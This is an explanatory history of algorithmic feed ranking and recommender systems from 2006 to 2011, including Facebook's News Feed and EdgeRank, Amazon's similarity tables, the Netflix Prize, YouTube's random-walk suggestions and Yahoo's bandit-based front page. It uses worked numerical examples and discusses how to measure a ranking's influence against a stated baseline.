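# Algorithmic feed ranking and recommender systems before large language models, 2006 to 2016

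## What a ranked feed is and what it means for a machine to influence attention

A recommender system is software that picks items for a user from a large collection, using records of past behaviour. Online shops use it to suggest products, and film services use it to suggest films. Social networks and video sites use it to fill the *feed*, the list of posts or videos that a service assembles for a user and refreshes at each visit. Between 2006 and 2016, the largest of these services moved from human selection, popularity lists and time order to models that predict what each user will click on, watch or react to. People still disagree about how much this change altered what users read, watched and thought, partly because they mean different things by "influence".

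Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* gave 1,500 as the median number of posts that a Facebook user could see in a day in 2013. Suppose one such user, Ana, has time for 50. She will miss the other 1,450 whatever Facebook does, but the order of the list determines which ones. If the newest come first and posts arrive evenly round the clock, her 50 posts cover the last 48 minutes. Her sister's engagement announcement from twelve hours ago is about 750 places down. An account that posts forty times a day is far more likely than her sister, who posted once, to have a post in those 48 minutes.

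A *chronological feed* shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. In a *ranked feed*, a computer selects and orders the items by a score. Sorting by time is also an algorithm, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), although people often treat the chronological feed as having none. It also tends to give more reach to accounts that already have a lot. Order seems to matter even among posts that reach the screen. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, reports that the rate at which users liked or reposted a post varied strongly with how high it had appeared in the feed. Such data cannot fully separate the effect of a post's position from the post's appeal unless the order is random.

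### Who or what sets the order

People can set the order of items, as when a newspaper editor arranges the front page or a video site's staff choose what goes on the home page. Everyone then sees the same arrangement.

Engineers can also write a formula and choose its numbers themselves. They might give a photo three points and a text post one, double the score if Ana wrote to the poster this week, and halve it for each day of age. These numbers, called *hand-set weights*, reflect what the engineers believe about people's tastes. A popularity list is similar. It ranks items by counting what users do, but a person chose that rule, and it doesn't adapt to the individual reader. YouTube, in an account of its recommendation system, says its early software ranked videos by popularity for one big "Trending" page. Few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches and from links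 on other sites.

Engineers can instead let machine learning set the numbers. A *learned model* is a ranking formula whose numbers a training program fits to records of user behaviour. If photos get more clicks than text, the fitted numbers will reflect that without anyone deciding that photos should rank higher. They may also favour photos for Ana and events for her neighbour.

Strictly speaking, machine learning influences attention only when a learned model ranks the feed. A hand-written formula or an editor can shift attention just as much, but in both cases a person judged what deserved attention and could explain why.

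### How a model learns from clicks, and how companies test it

Each time the service shows a user a post, it records who posted it, whether it was a photo or a link, how old it was, how often the user had clicked on that account before, and whether the user clicked this time. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights on these features. For each record, the program computes the probability of a click, compares it with what happened, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After millions of records, the program predicts clicks tolerably well and can apply the weights to posts the user has never seen. Narayanan explains that the model in effect estimates how similar users reacted to similar posts. If people who click on what Ana clicks on have been opening a certain recipe, the recipe moves up her feed. Predictions for any one person remain poor. Narayanan says that users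 on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and that the systems' power lies in their aggregate effect.

*Engagement* means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. A company may want revenue, or satisfied users who come back next year, but it has no good way of tracing either to showing someone a particular post. Companies can record engagement immediately and for every post, so it is the usual *ranking objective*, the quantity that a ranking system is built to increase.

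Choosing the objective remains a human job even when a model makes all the predictions. Facebook's formula from 2018, as Narayanan reconstructs it from leaked documents and the company's own descriptions, multiplied the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight that engineers had set, and added up the results. Leaving out comments and some later adjustments, it looked like this:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reshare × probability of a reshare)

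Suppose Ana has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 0.1% chance of resharing it, while for post B the chances are 5% and 1%. In 2018 Facebook counted a reshare thirty times as much as a like. Post A then scores 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23 and post B scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so B ranks first. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. With the model's predictions unchanged, A now scores about 0.20 and B about 0.07, so A ranks first.

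Human rules also apply at other points. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, by the Facebook managers Lada, Wang and Yan, follows an invented user, Juan, through the process. The system gathers more than a thousand candidate posts, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Heavier models predict Juan's likes, comments and other reactions to each post, and the system combines these predictions into one score and sorts the posts by it. A final pass applies rules about variety, so that he does not get several videos in a row.

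To test whether a new version of the ranking does better than the old one, a company runs an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to one version or the other. With large groups, random assignment evens out age, taste and other traits, so a difference in average behaviour comes from the ranking, within a calculable margin of error. A *holdout group* is a randomly chosen set of users whom the company keeps on the old system for comparison. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, states that tests before a launch typically run for one or two weeks, while teams measure their own performance against a holdout group over six to twelve months. The claim that a platform "maximises clicks" is therefore ambiguous, since clicks could be the goal of the whole company,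 a team's measure of its performance against the holdout group, the test that a new feature must pass, or a term in the ranking formula.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), by Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, reports an experiment the company ran on 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. Netflix froze the recommender system for a control group, while the other subscribers in the experiment received each improvement as it came out. The improvements raised total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. Both groups had a strong recommender throughout, so the experiment measured the effect of 60 days of engineering and could not show the effect of recommendation itself.

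Randomised tests can miss effects that appear slowly. In an example from Narayanan, Facebook found that extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A more serious problem is that the method depends on each user's behaviour being independent of everyone else's. If a ranking system leads people to post angrier things, both groups see the angrier posts, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the change. Cunningham and colleagues make a related point about the platforms' long-running tests of chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on the people who make the posts.

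### Influence compared with what

An A/B test compares two versions of a system, but people talking casually about algorithms tend to mention only one. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, objected to the word "amplification" in proposed laws because its meaning is not always clear. A post can only be amplified relative to the reach it would have had under some other arrangement, and several arrangements could serve as that baseline.

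Suppose that Ana's ranked feed puts 20 posts about football among the 50 that she reads. The figures for the alternatives are invented too.

| Alternative to the ranked feed | Football posts Ana would have read | Influence of the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 8 | +12 |
| Editor's selection | 12 | +8 |
| Popularity list | 25 | −5 |

The ranked feed is the same in every row. It showed Ana more football than the chronological feed would have, and less than the popularity list would have. Influence is therefore a difference from a stated alternative, and the *net effect* of ranking is the difference between what users did under it and what they would have done under that alternative.

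Real estimates of a recommender's effect also depend on what it is compared with. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled the choices of two million American Netflix users among some 7,000 titles, then simulated replacing Netflix's recommender. Engagement, here the chance that a user plays anything on a given day, would fall by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% with one popularity list for everybody, and by 4% with matrix factorisation, a learned method of the kind Netflix used about ten years earlier. These are simulations by people with a financial stake in Netflix or paid work for it, and the version of matrix factorisation they used was plain and untuned. They also checked the model against a real experiment in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less to groups of about a million users each. The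 predicted shifts in viewing correlated well with the observed ones (0.86), but the experiment made only small changes to the recommendations and never removed them.

A ranking model can do better or worse than a human editor, depending on the reader and the day's news. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports a field experiment of more than 20 weeks on the home page of a large German news outlet. At each visit, readers were randomly shown either the editor's order or a version that kept the first three articles in place and let a learned model choose the fourth. The model's choices drew about 4% more clicks in the fourth position than the editor's, and 18.5% more among readers with 50 earlier visits. The editor did better for readers about whom the model had little personal data and on days of surprising news.

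Whether ranking narrows what people read also depends on what it is compared with. In the German experiment, the model reduced the variety of topics each reader clicked on, and the reduction grew over successive visits. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of milder personalisation at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. For one month, a personalised model supplied 20% of the ranking score, and the comparison was the newspaper's existing non-personalised ranking. Readers who got the personalised version clicked more and read a wider range of articles. The two results need not conflict, because the experiments differed in the amount of personalisation, duration and measure of variety, and the German effect appeared only after a lag. Neither result shows that ranking narrows or widens reading in general.

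The chronological feed, apparently the simplest alternative to a ranked feed, is often not purely chronological in practice. Cunningham and colleagues note that in platforms' long-running tests, the "chronological" groups usually kept some quality filters and variety rules, while the ranked feeds they were compared with used many factors besides predicted engagement.

### Seeing, choosing and believing

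Ranking directly affects only which items people see and how high they appear on the screen. Whether people click, watch to the end or open the app again the next day depends both on ranking and on what they already wanted. Any effect on their beliefs, opinions and feelings about other groups is less direct. Server logs record what people see and do, but measuring beliefs and feelings requires surveys, which are smaller and noisier.

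The share of viewing that comes from recommendations can be much larger than their effect on what people choose. Aridor and colleagues estimate that recommendations accounted for roughly 80% of the 97 billion hours watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026. This is *machine-ranked time*, meaning time spent on items that a learned model selected or ordered, whether or not the user would have found them anyway. In the simulation, switching to a popularity list reduced the chance that a user played anything on a given day by 12%. That figure can't be subtracted from the 80%, which is a share of hours. But it suggests that most people who open Netflix in the evening would still have found something to watch with the popularity list.

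Zielnicki and colleagues also broke down the gap for individual titles. They compared the chance that a user watches a title Netflix recommends to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference came from selection, meaning that the software had picked people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Just under 7% came from exposure, the increase in the chance of watching that a recommendation produces for any user. The remaining 42% came from targeting, because the chosen users responded more strongly to a recommendation than others would have.

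Beliefs are harder to change, or at least the changes are harder to detect. The workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise concluded that ranking changes can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but seldom shift attitudes enough for a typical experiment to detect. Effects that are small, slow or shared by both groups in an experiment could still exist. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that did find a change. Active users were randomly assigned to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction, but did not change partisanship or hostility between the parties. Moving people the other way had no comparable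 effect, partly because users of the ranked feed had begun to follow conservative activists and kept following them once their feed was chronological again.

### What a baseline year is for

That asymmetry makes it hard to compare the present with a time before machines had much influence on what people read. A *baseline year* is the year against which someone measures later change. A researcher who asks how language models have affected reading habits or public opinion must pick one, and if learned models already ordered much of what people read in that year, the comparison captures only the effects added since. The comparison also has no holdout group, and phones, prices, politics and the users themselves all changed along with the feeds. If earlier ranking partly shaped which accounts people follow today, switching it off now does not restore the feed they would have had without it.

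Whether any year after about 2012 can serve as a baseline free of large machine-learning influence depends on how much time people spent on machine-ranked items that year and how much the ranking changed the outcome compared with a stated alternative. The answer may also differ by outcome, since learned models may have ordered much of what people saw in a given year while barely changing what they believed. A figure from Netflix, where the alternative might be a list of popular films, will not answer the question for Facebook, where the alternative might be friends' posts in chronological order.

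## 2006 to 2009: hand-set weights and recommendations from ratings

Facebook had no feed until it launched News Feed on 5 September 2006. Before then, users logged in to a page of personal notices, such as who had written on their profile, and clicked through friends' profiles to find out what was new. News Feed gathered friends' new photos, comments, group memberships and changes of relationship status on each user's home page. It did not begin as a chronological list of friends' posts, although people often describe it that way.

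Many users hated the News Feed. KultureGeek's *Comment l'ouverture de Facebook au grand public a transformé le Web social* reports that one protest group had hundreds of thousands of members. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old*, which draws on the recollections of the team that built the feed, reports that protest groups grew to millions. Facebook had only about ten million users at the time, so the lower figure is easier to believe, unless the higher one counts people who joined several groups more than once. Facebook's managers noticed that the feed was helping the protest spread and took this as a sign that the feed worked.

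The protesters objected mainly to exposure. Anyone who visited a profile could already see that its owner was single again, but now the news went automatically to all the owner's friends. Three days after the launch, Facebook (2006) added settings that let users keep particular activities out of the feed, such as commenting on a photo or adding a friend. Privacy International's *Facebook introduces News Feed* points out that users still could not switch the feed off. The settings also gave users no control over the order of the stories, which Facebook was already choosing.

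### Turning knobs

In its launch announcement, quoted in MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*, Facebook offered "a personalized list of news stories throughout the day". The company had been planning an ordered list for some time. Its patent application *Generating a feed of stories personalized for members of a social network*, filed on 11 August 2006, describes software that works out a user's "affinity" for each story from the user's relationships and past activity, and displays the stories in order of affinity. In the application's example, a story about the user's brother having a baby appears above one about two other members breaking up. A companion application, quoted in InternetNews' *Facebook Lands Patent for News Feed*, covers ordering news items and limiting how many appear.

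A patent application shows what a company wanted to protect, which may differ from what it put on the site. Chris Cox, who worked on the first version, later described the early ranking more modestly as "turning knobs", according to MarTech. He and a colleague set the weights by hand, using their own judgment, angry emails and conversations with users to decide when to show slightly more photos or slightly fewer stories from outside applications.

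The belief that the feed was once chronological probably comes from changes Facebook made in 2008 and 2009. According to Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign* (2009), News Feed started as an algorithmic selection of friends' most interesting activity, and a series of changes in 2008 and early 2009 turned it into a real-time stream. In March 2009 Facebook replaced "Top Stories" with "Recent Updates" as the default view. In October it went back to showing what it considered the most interesting news of the past day, as Ortutay reported in *Facebook tweaks home page based on feedback* (2009). Anyone who joined in the spring of 2009 would remember a chronological feed that Facebook later replaced with an algorithmic one. The World Economic Forum's article also dates Facebook's ordering algorithm to 2009, which is three years too late if Cox, the launch announcement and Adweek are right.

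### EdgeRank

At some point after November 2007, when Facebook opened the site to pages for businesses and organisations and the number of competing stories grew, the company moved from loose knobs to a formula called EdgeRank. An *edge* is any interaction with a post, including the act of posting it. A like, a comment or a tag on a photo each adds another. The formula gives every edge a value and adds them up:

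score of a post = sum over its edges of (affinity × weight × time decay)

Affinity measures how close the user is to the person who created the edge. Weight depends on the kind of interaction, so a comment may count for more than a like. Time decay shrinks the value as the edge gets older.

Suppose Ana's sister posted a photo this morning and a colleague asked a question a few minutes ago. The numbers below are invented.

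| Edge | Affinity | Weight | Time decay | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister posts photo | 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Cousin likes photo | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| School friend likes photo | 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Colleague posts question | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Ben comments on question | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

The photo scores 1.50 and the question 1.40, so the photo comes first. An engineer who wants more conversation on the site then raises the weight of a comment from 2 to 3. Ben's comment now adds 1.50 to the question's score, bringing it to 1.90. The photo has no comments and stays at 1.50, so it drops to second. Neither Ana nor her friends have done anything differently, and the same change reorders the feed of every other user who has a lightly commented post just above a heavily commented one.

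Ben's comment adds as much as it does because Ana knows him. If it had come from someone with whom she has an affinity of 0.1, it would have added only 0.30 at the higher weight, and the question would have scored 0.70. The first few reactions can therefore decide which circle of friends a post reaches. As Everwas' blog post *EdgeRank, the Facebook Newsfeed Algorithm* (2010) explained, if a user's school friends are the first to comment on a post, it rises in the feeds of other school friends, who may comment in turn, while friends from graduate school may never see it.

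EdgeRank personalised each user's feed without machine learning, using affinity scores based on that user's behaviour. It added up past interactions, whereas Facebook's 2018 formula added up predictions of how the user would react. Facebook replaced EdgeRank with a learned model around 2011.

People outside Facebook knew none of this at the time. Two Facebook engineers made the formula public in April 2010 at f8, the company's developer conference, according to Social Media Today's *The Complete Facebook Success Formula Every Marketer Should Know*. They outlined it without giving the numbers. The Next Web (2011) was still relying on an experiment by a news site, The Daily Beast, to guess how the formula worked, and noted that only insiders knew exactly. The claim that engineers set the weights by hand before 2010 therefore rests mostly on later accounts by Facebook's own staff. There is no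 public record of how the company calculated affinity or whether the calculation used any fitted numbers.

### Amazon's table of similar products

By then, online shops relied more than Facebook did on customers' behaviour to supply the numbers. *Amazon.com Recommendations* (2003), by Linden, Smith and York, described Amazon's method, item-to-item collaborative filtering. *Collaborative filtering* predicts one person's choices from the recorded choices of many others. One way to do this is to find customers with similar purchases and suggest what they bought, but with tens of millions of customers, that search takes too long to run while a page loads.

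Amazon compared products instead of people, and did so in advance. For each product, a program went through all the customers who had bought it and noted what else they had bought. It then gave each pair of products a similarity score. If every purchase counts as one, a common version of the score is:

similarity = buyers of both ÷ √(buyers of the first × buyers of the second)

If 100 people have bought a book about bread, 400 have bought a baking stone, and 40 have bought both, the similarity is 40 ÷ √(100 × 400), or 0.2. A bestselling novel with a million buyers may share 60 of them with the bread book, more than the baking stone does, but its similarity is only 0.006. The division keeps the bestseller from being recommended with every item in the shop. When Ana buys the bread book, the site looks up its row in the finished table and suggests the baking stone.

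No one at Amazon has to decide that bread books go with baking stones, but an engineer chose the similarity formula. In this form, the method doesn't test its predictions against later purchases and adjust itself. It is between a popularity list and a learned model, but closer to the learned model because its table contains millions of numbers that no person judged.

### The Netflix Prize

A contest run by Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, was a clearer case of machine learning. In October 2006, a month after News Feed launched, Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its subscribers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software, Cinematch. It released just over 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that about 480,000 subscribers had given to 17,770 films. Contestants had to predict other ratings that Netflix had held back. A table of the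 released ratings, with a row for every subscriber and a column for every film, would have about 8.5 billion cells, nearly 99% of them empty.

Netflix measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error. This is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, so a few large misses raise it more than many small ones. Cinematch had an error of 0.9525 stars on the test ratings, and the prize required 0.8572.

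Much of the progress came from *matrix factorisation*, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky, members of the winning team, explained in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009). The method describes each subscriber and each film by a short list of numbers, called factors, and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match:

predicted rating = μ + b(user) + b(film) + p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

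Here μ is the average of all ratings, b(user) is how far this subscriber's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and b(film) is the same for the film. The p's are the subscriber's factors and the q's are the film's.

If the average rating is 3.6 stars, Ana tends to rate films 0.2 stars below average, and this film tends to be rated 0.4 stars above average, the prediction is 3.8 stars before accounting for Ana's particular taste. In a model with only two factors, Ana's values might be 0.6 and 0.4, and the film's 1.0 and −0.5. Multiplying the values for each factor and adding the results gives 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, which raises the prediction to 4.2 stars.

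The factors come from training, which works much as it does for a model that predicts clicks. After each prediction of a known rating, with e standing for the actual rating minus the predicted one, the program nudges each of the subscriber's factors by

change in p = γ × (e × q − λ × p)

and each of the film's factors in the same way, with p and q exchanged. The small number γ sets the size of the step. The term with λ pulls the factors towards zero, because a subscriber with only three ratings would otherwise get extreme factors that fit those three and nothing else. If Ana gives the film 3 stars, e is −1.2, and the next prediction for her and that film comes out a little lower. After many passes through the data, films that appeal to the same people end up with similar factors. Nobody labels them. One factor may turn out to separate broad comedies from serious dramas, and others may have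 no obvious meaning.

In September 2009 Netflix gave the prize to a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which had reached an error of 0.8567 by blending hundreds of models. A rival team matched that error to four decimal places but lost because it submitted its entry about twenty minutes later.

Netflix never used the winning blend. Amatriain and Basilico, who worked on its recommendations, explained in *Netflix Recommendations* (2012) that the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. The company did adopt matrix factorisation and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple kind of neural network, from the team that led the contest after its first year. Together these methods reduced the error to about 0.88. Before Netflix could use them, engineers had to adapt them to handle more than five billion ratings instead of the contest's 100 million. Meanwhile, subscribers had begun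 to stream films, so Netflix could record what they watched and had less need to ask for star ratings.

The contest measured accuracy on films that people had already chosen to rate. An error on a film far down Ana's list counted as much as an error on the film at the top, so a 10% smaller error does not imply any particular change in what people rented.

### YouTube before personal recommendations

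Ratings were little help to YouTube. Netflix had fewer than 100,000 titles and plenty of ratings, while YouTube had an estimated 45 million videos, few ratings and hardly any reliable descriptions of their contents. YouTube's staff picked some videos to feature on the home page, and its software listed the newest and the most viewed. Popularity lists and featured spots reinforced each other, since a video on the home page collected views and climbed the list.

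Baluja, Seth and colleagues (2008), in *Video Suggestion and Discovery for YouTube*, proposed basing suggestions on which videos people watched. The simplest method, similar to Amazon's, is to suggest a video to Ana if people who watched the last two videos she watched also watched that one. But counting shared viewers favours popular videos, so someone who has watched clips of a little-known footballer gets the most popular football videos instead of more clips of that player.

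Their alternative treats users and videos as points in a network and links each user to every video that user has watched. A program starts at Ana, moves to a random video she has watched, then to a random viewer of that video, then to a random video that viewer has watched, and so on. In the version that did best for frequent viewers, each walk has a 1/4 chance of ending at each user, with nothing recorded. At each video, it has a 1/4 chance of recording the video and ending, a 1/4 chance of ending with nothing recorded, and a 1/2 chance of continuing. Only three walks in eight (3/4 × 1/2) therefore get from Ana to a second viewer, and about one in seven reach a third. After many walks, the videos recorded most often, apart from those Ana has already seen, become her recommendations. A video ranks high if several short routes connect it to her. Ending walks early matters because a hugely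 popular video leads to viewers who have nothing else in common with her. For speed, the researchers used an equivalent calculation that passes labels between neighbouring points and averages them.

They tested the method on viewing records from July to September 2007. After removing users and videos with too little data, they had about 1.1 million users and 12.5 million views. They gave each algorithm the first 46 days of records and tested how well it predicted what the same people would watch in the next 46. Recommending the most popular video the user had not seen succeeded about 8% of the time, a fairly good result for such a simple rule. At most levels of precision, over longer lists, the random walks found about 17% more of the videos people later watched than the best co-viewing list did.

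The average results don't show how much performance differed between light and heavy users. The overall popularity list made the best first suggestion for people who had watched a single video, but the worst for those with around 100 views, presumably because a frequent viewer who has missed a huge hit probably doesn't want it. For these heavier users, the random walk with early exits beat its nearest competitor by nearly 50%. Most users watched few videos, so the software had enough data to make good recommendations for only a minority.

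Baluja and colleagues also pointed out a limit of their test, which used old records and showed nobody a recommendation. If the method picked a video that Ana would have loved but never came across, the test counted a failure, because it gave credit only for videos she found on her own. The test could rank methods by how well they predicted viewing, but it could not estimate how much viewing any of them would cause. The researchers suggested that gains of this size often mean tens or hundreds of millions of clicks on a site as large as YouTube, but only a live experiment could have shown that.

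### What a baseline year of 2008 would contain

By the time the paper appeared in April 2008, YouTube had a "Recommended" section beside "New" and "Popular". YouTube says it began work on its recommendation system that year. A researcher could use 2008 as a baseline for online video when personal recommendations existed but search, outside links and popularity still accounted for most viewing. Shopping and film rental would need an earlier baseline, because Amazon had described its table of similar products in 2003 and Netflix was predicting its subscribers' ratings before the contest began.

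Facebook is harder to classify because its feed changed during the period. In early 2008 it ranked stories by weights its staff had chosen, but by spring 2009 it showed them as they came in. Comparing a later machine-learned feed with the 2008 version would measure what machine learning added to human judgement, while comparing it with the 2009 version would measure the effect of ranking as a whole. Facebook's user base also changed. Dark Reading's *Facebook Wins Second News Feed Patent* (2010) gives 12 million active users for December 2006 and more than 500 million account-holders by late 2010, so nearly all the users a researcher might study in 2010 had joined after the feed's first few months.

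## 2009 to 2011: models trained on clicks begin to order the page

By the end of 2008, a learned model was choosing stories for Yahoo's front page, then one of the most visited pages on the internet, so 2008 is already late for a news baseline without machine learning. *Online Models for Content Optimization* describes the system, which Agarwal, Chen and colleagues built at Yahoo. It handled several hundred million visits a day, but many visitors came for email or the weather, so the number of visits is a poor guide to how much news they read.

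### Yahoo's front page

The page's main panel showed four stories, and the one in the first position drew a large share of the clicks. Editors kept a pool of 16 stories, adding a few every few hours and removing old ones. Before the site used the model, editors also picked the four to display, and every visitor saw the same four at any moment.

The researchers first tried to predict clicks from past records, using each visitor's age, gender, location and interests, and each story's category and title words. This worked poorly because one sports story could draw far more clicks than another with the same features, and most stories lasted only six to eight hours. The researchers then decided to measure each story's popularity while it was live.

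On a small random share of visits, Yahoo showed the stories in rotation, which gave each story about 300 to 400 showings in the first position every five minutes. Every five minutes, the model used these showings to update its estimate of each story's click rate, then put the story with the highest estimate in the first position for most other visitors.

Unlike a most-viewed list, this method rotates stories so that each gets the same exposure. Differences in clicks therefore come from the stories and not from their positions.

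Five minutes of clicks still make a noisy measurement. If 400 showings produce 20 clicks, the observed rate is 5%, but a true rate of 4% or 6% could easily have produced the same count. The model converted each count into log-odds:

y = log(clicks + 0.5) − log(showings − clicks + 0.5)

For 20 clicks in 400 showings, y is about −2.92. The model treated this as a noisy reading of an underlying level that changes over time:

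level now = level five minutes ago + trend + random change

The trend is often downward because people stop clicking on a story they have already seen. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy readings, combined each new reading with the earlier ones and gave less weight to readings based on few showings.

For a month, Yahoo randomly assigned some visitors to the editors' choices and others to one of three models. All three models raised the click rate by 30% to 60% compared with the editors' choices, mainly because more people clicked rather than because the same people clicked more often. Two of the models also used visitors' age and gender, but they did no better than the one that showed everyone the same stories.

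Agarwal and colleagues had not expected that, because tastes differed between groups. Some stories, for instance, had a click rate among men at least twice their overall rate. But the editors had filled the pool with stories of broad appeal, and even among men, one of those usually got more clicks than the stories that appealed especially to men. When the researchers divided visitors by age and gender, the most popular story overall was also the group's favourite about 65% of the time. They calculated that choosing separately for each group could add only about 1% to the click rate.

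The 30% to 60% gain therefore came from choosing quickly among 16 stories that editors had already approved. Editors could also overrule the model, for example to put breaking news first. At the end of 2009, Yahoo's chief executive, Carol Bartz, said that click rates in the panel had more than doubled since the company began combining its software with its editors' expertise (quoted in Agarwal, 2011). The month-long experiment is better evidence of what the model did, because Bartz's figure compares two periods and includes the effect of whatever else changed between them.

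### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

Showing stories at random loses clicks, because most of them are not the best available, but showing only the current favourite risks missing a better one. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Yahoo's rotation was close to the simplest solution, ε-greedy, which shows a random story a fixed share of the time and the current favourite otherwise.

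Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, proposed a method that explores the stories it knows least about and makes separate estimates for different kinds of reader. They called it LinUCB. It describes each visitor by six numbers. Five measure how closely the visitor resembles each of five groups of readers, and the sixth is always 1. The researchers derived the groups from more than a thousand traits, including age, gender, location and past reading on Yahoo's sites. At each visit, the program does the following:

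1. For every story in the pool, it estimates the chance that this visitor will click, based on how similar visitors responded to that story.
2. It adds a bonus, which is larger if few similar visitors have seen the story.
3. It shows the story with the highest total.
4. It records whether the visitor clicked and updates its numbers for that story.

With x standing for the visitor's six numbers, the total for a story is

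score = θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first term is the estimated chance of a click, and θ holds six weights the program has fitted for this story. The second term is the bonus, and α controls how much the program explores. A is a six-by-six table summarising which kinds of visitor have seen the story. It starts with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After each showing, the program adds xxᵀ to A, and if the visitor clicked, it adds x to a running total b. The new weights are θ = A⁻¹b.

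If each visitor belongs to exactly one group and the sixth number is left out, the estimate simplifies to clicks ÷ (showings + 1) and the bonus to α ÷ √(showings + 1), counting only showings to that group. In this invented example, α is 0.2 and the counts come from Ana's group.

| Story | Showings | Clicks | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 399 | 24 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
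| Comet | 24 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Ana sees the comet story, although the program estimates that she is more likely to click the election story. If she clicks, the comet's score rises to about 0.12 and it stays on top for her group. If she and the next four visitors from her group all ignore it, its score drops just below 0.07 and the election story comes back.

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on records of about 36 million visits from one week in May 2009. On each of these visits, Yahoo had shown a randomly chosen story. The researchers went through the visits in order and had the program pick a story for each. If its pick matched the story the visitor had seen, they counted the visit and let the program learn from the result. Otherwise they discarded the visit. With 20 stories in the pool, they would keep about one visit in 20. Because Yahoo had picked the stories at random, the visits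 they kept form a fair sample of how people respond to the program's choices. The 2008 test of YouTube's random walks lacked this advantage because its records contained only videos that people had found without the new method.

LinUCB's click rate was 12.5% higher than that of ε-greedy, which learned which stories were popular but treated all visitors alike. The 12.5% figure does not compare LinUCB with editors. The table below gives click rates relative to that of a randomly chosen story, counting only visits on which the program used what it had learned without exploring.

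| Method | Relative click rate |
|---|---|
| Random story | 1.00 |
| ε-greedy, same for all visitors | 1.60 |
| Separate popularity estimates for five groups, with a bonus for uncertainty | 1.78 |
| LinUCB | 1.80 |

Most of the improvement over showing random stories came from knowing which stories were popular. Sorting visitors into five groups provided nearly all the rest, so LinUCB's finer description of each visitor added very little here. Another version of LinUCB shared some weights between stories, so that clicks on one politics story improved its predictions for the next. This helped most when data were scarce. With only 1% of the visits, this version beat ε-greedy by 20%, compared with 12% for ordinary LinUCB.

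The replay method assumes that each visit is independent of the others. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), a companion paper, treats this as a reasonable approximation for Yahoo's front page. But Agarwal and colleagues had found that a story's click rate falls as the same people keep seeing it. What visitors in the records had already seen depended on what Yahoo was showing at the time, not on what LinUCB would have shown them, so the gain on a live page could have been larger or smaller than 12.5%. Agarwal and colleagues' live test of personalisation, which used different models and an earlier pool of stories, had found no gain.

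### Google personalises news and search

Google had already personalised its news site, using collaborative filtering to recommend articles to each user in near real time. Agarwal and colleagues identified a 2007 paper on Google News by Das, Datar and Garg as the closest earlier work to their own. Collaborative filtering is hard to apply to news because it relies on past clicks, which new articles and new visitors don't have.

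Google News also drew on a large pool of articles, unedited by Google's staff, from sites around the world. Agarwal and colleagues thought personalisation would probably work there, even though it had added nothing with their own pool of 16 stories. A large pool contains articles that a few people want very much and most people don't want at all. It also contains bad articles, so a ranking system can raise the click rate just by avoiding them.

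In December 2009 Google extended personalised search to people who were not signed in, using past searches and clicks linked to a cookie in their browser. Two people who typed the same words could now get the same links in a different order, even if neither had asked for personalisation. The launch shows how many people the feature could reach, but not how often it reordered their results or changed what they read. Search software also has less to choose than feed software does, because the user has already named a subject.

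### Facebook's changes in October 2009 and early 2011

In *More Sharing through The Stream*, Elman (2009) told developers that Facebook's real-time stream of spring 2009 would contain all the posts friends had published themselves, but not the one-line stories that applications published automatically. The stream was a chronological list in the middle of the page. A separate Highlights area at the side selected items by popularity, featuring those that a user's friends had interacted with.

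On 23 October 2009 Facebook moved its selection of stories to the middle of the home page. Facebook's *Simplifying the Stream* (2009), written for developers, described two new views. News Feed would show popular content, chosen by an algorithm partly by counting likes and comments, while Live Feed would show all recent stories from a large number of the user's friends. The Next Web's *Facebook launches new homepage feed* (2009) reported that News Feed would be the default and that the algorithm also considered closeness to the person posting. TechNewsWorld confirmed that users now saw News Feed when they logged in and had to switch to see Live Feed. Facebook had about 300 million users by then. The number who switched is unknown, but defaults usually matter because many people don't change them.

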